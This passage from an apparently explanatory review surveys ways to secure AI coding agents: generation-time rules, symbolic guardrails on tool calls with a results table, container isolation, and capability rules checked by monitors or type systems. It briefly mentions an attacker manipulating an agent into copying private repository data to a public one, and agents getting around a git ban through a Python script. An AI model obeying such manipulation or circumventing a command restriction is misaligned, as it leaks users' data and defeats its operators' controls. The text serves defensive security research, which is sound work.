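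Such rules are hard to apply to an unfinished program, because the code that cleans a customer's name may come in the next line. Livshits sees more promise in diffusion models, which produce a whole draft at once and then refine it, so a rule can apply to the complete program. Livshits expects repairs to be easy in that case, because most security fixes are local and many take only a line or two.

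The evidence supports part of this argument. People seem to review agents' code less than they used to, and scanners that only advise the model miss a lot. Using several models also has limits. For 56% of the tasks in Wu, Ge and colleagues' study, none of the six agents wrote a working and secure solution. But AI review is more useful than the fire metaphor suggests, since the agents in Sun and colleagues' study recognised about 70% of the vulnerabilities they had just written.

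The case for enforcing rules during generation is weaker. Livshits reports no experiment, and the TypeScript experiments with constrained decoding showed how much damage a checker can do when it wrongly blocks valid code. A guarantee also doesn't depend on when the rule is applied. If its analysis is sound, a gate that rejects every finished draft in which untrusted text can reach a query gives the same protection as a decoder that never writes such code.

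Some fixes are also larger than Livshits suggests. The median fix in Wu, Ge and colleagues' benchmark changed 18 lines, though they deliberately chose larger fixes. More importantly, hard rules suit flaws that look the same in every program. They can prevent memory errors, as can the no-crash proofs that Claude wrote for 123 libraries. But they can't enforce limits on which customers may see which orders until someone specifies those limits.

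### Rules for what an agent does

An agent can also do harm while building software, even if the finished code is secure. It might delete a database or send a password to the wrong place. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues) describes an incident in which an attacker manipulated an agent into copying data from a private code repository to a public one.

They studied how many rules about such actions a program could enforce. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security, and found that 85% gave the agent no rules or only vague goals such as discretion. They then examined three detailed policies for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant with access to medical records. They created the medical policy themselves, generating most of it with a language model.

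Hong and colleagues judged that symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements that the three policies placed on the agent's behaviour. Most needed only a simple check on a tool call. For example, the tool that cancels a ticket can verify that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. Others needed a fixed order of actions, such as requiring the customer to log in before the agent can use any tool, or a confirmation message that the harness itself sends.

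The remaining quarter concerned things like tone, invented facts and common sense. A program can enforce some of these in a cruder form. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program can't reliably judge what counts as asking, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer has used the word "compensation". That would frustrate a customer who says "refund me for the hotel", so the airline has to choose between blocking some real requests and allowing some offers that customers didn't ask for.

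Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the guardrails. Both versions had the full policy in their instructions.

| Setting and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
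| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the tools are designed to refuse calls that would. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as they did without the guardrails, though the gains were statistically significant only for the in-car and medical assistants. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps because the agent can see from the error message which rule blocked its call and try something else.

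These results may not carry over to coding agents. All three assistants had a fixed set of narrow tools, while a coding agent usually has a command line that can do almost anything. Hong and colleagues class coding agents as general-purpose, and none of the 55 benchmarks they found for general-purpose agents included concrete rules for the agent to follow across tasks.

### Restricting access instead of commands

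In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) consider a list of allowed or forbidden commands an insecure way to restrict an agent's command line. They cite reports of agents that got around a ban on the version-control command `git` by doing the same thing from a Python script. Asking the user to approve every command is safer in theory, but it removes most of the benefit of an agent, and they expect most developers to click "allow all" eventually.

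They recommend instead letting the agent work freely inside a container, a closed-off environment that holds only the project and no passwords or personal files. However the agent words a command, it can't steal secrets that aren't there. Even the key to the agent's own language model should stay outside the container, with separate software adding it to each request.

A finer version of the same idea gives the agent capabilities, which are explicit permissions to do particular things. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) treat an agent's run as a log of events and list rules that a monitor could enforce on it. One is that a sub-agent, a helper that an agent starts, must never have more power than its parent:

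capabilities(sub-agent) ⊆ capabilities(parent)

Another is that nobody may use a capability after losing it. In temporal logic, where □ means "from now on, always", this reads:

□(Revoke(c) → □ ¬Use(c))

Similar rules can require an agent to own a resource before deleting it, or forbid it from sending out anything derived from a confidential file. The monitor can check only the events it records. If a rule requires an agent to read an email before answering it, an agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then answers has obeyed the rule. Barke and Murali address this by forbidding everything the agent isn't explicitly permitted to do.

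A type system can check some of these rules before the code runs. Suppose that in some language a function can use the network only if it receives a value of type `Network`. An agent has to write the body of this function:

```
def countLines(file: ReadOnlyFile): Int
```

The function's inputs don't give it access to the network, so the compiler rejects any body that tries to send the file somewhere. It also rejects any body that tries to change the file. The agent can't get around this by rewording a command, as it could with the ban on `git`, because every route to the network requires a value the function wasn't given. A system like LACUNA, which checks generated Scala code against a required type before running it, could enforce this kind of rule.

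The protection works only if the language has no way to bypass the capability, such as a built-in function that opens a connection without it. Barke and Murali's essay doesn't measure how well capability rules work, and none of these studies tests them on coding agents doing ordinary work. Capabilities also limit only what an agent can access. An agent allowed to write to a shop's price table can still set every price to zero unless the shop adds a rule about prices.
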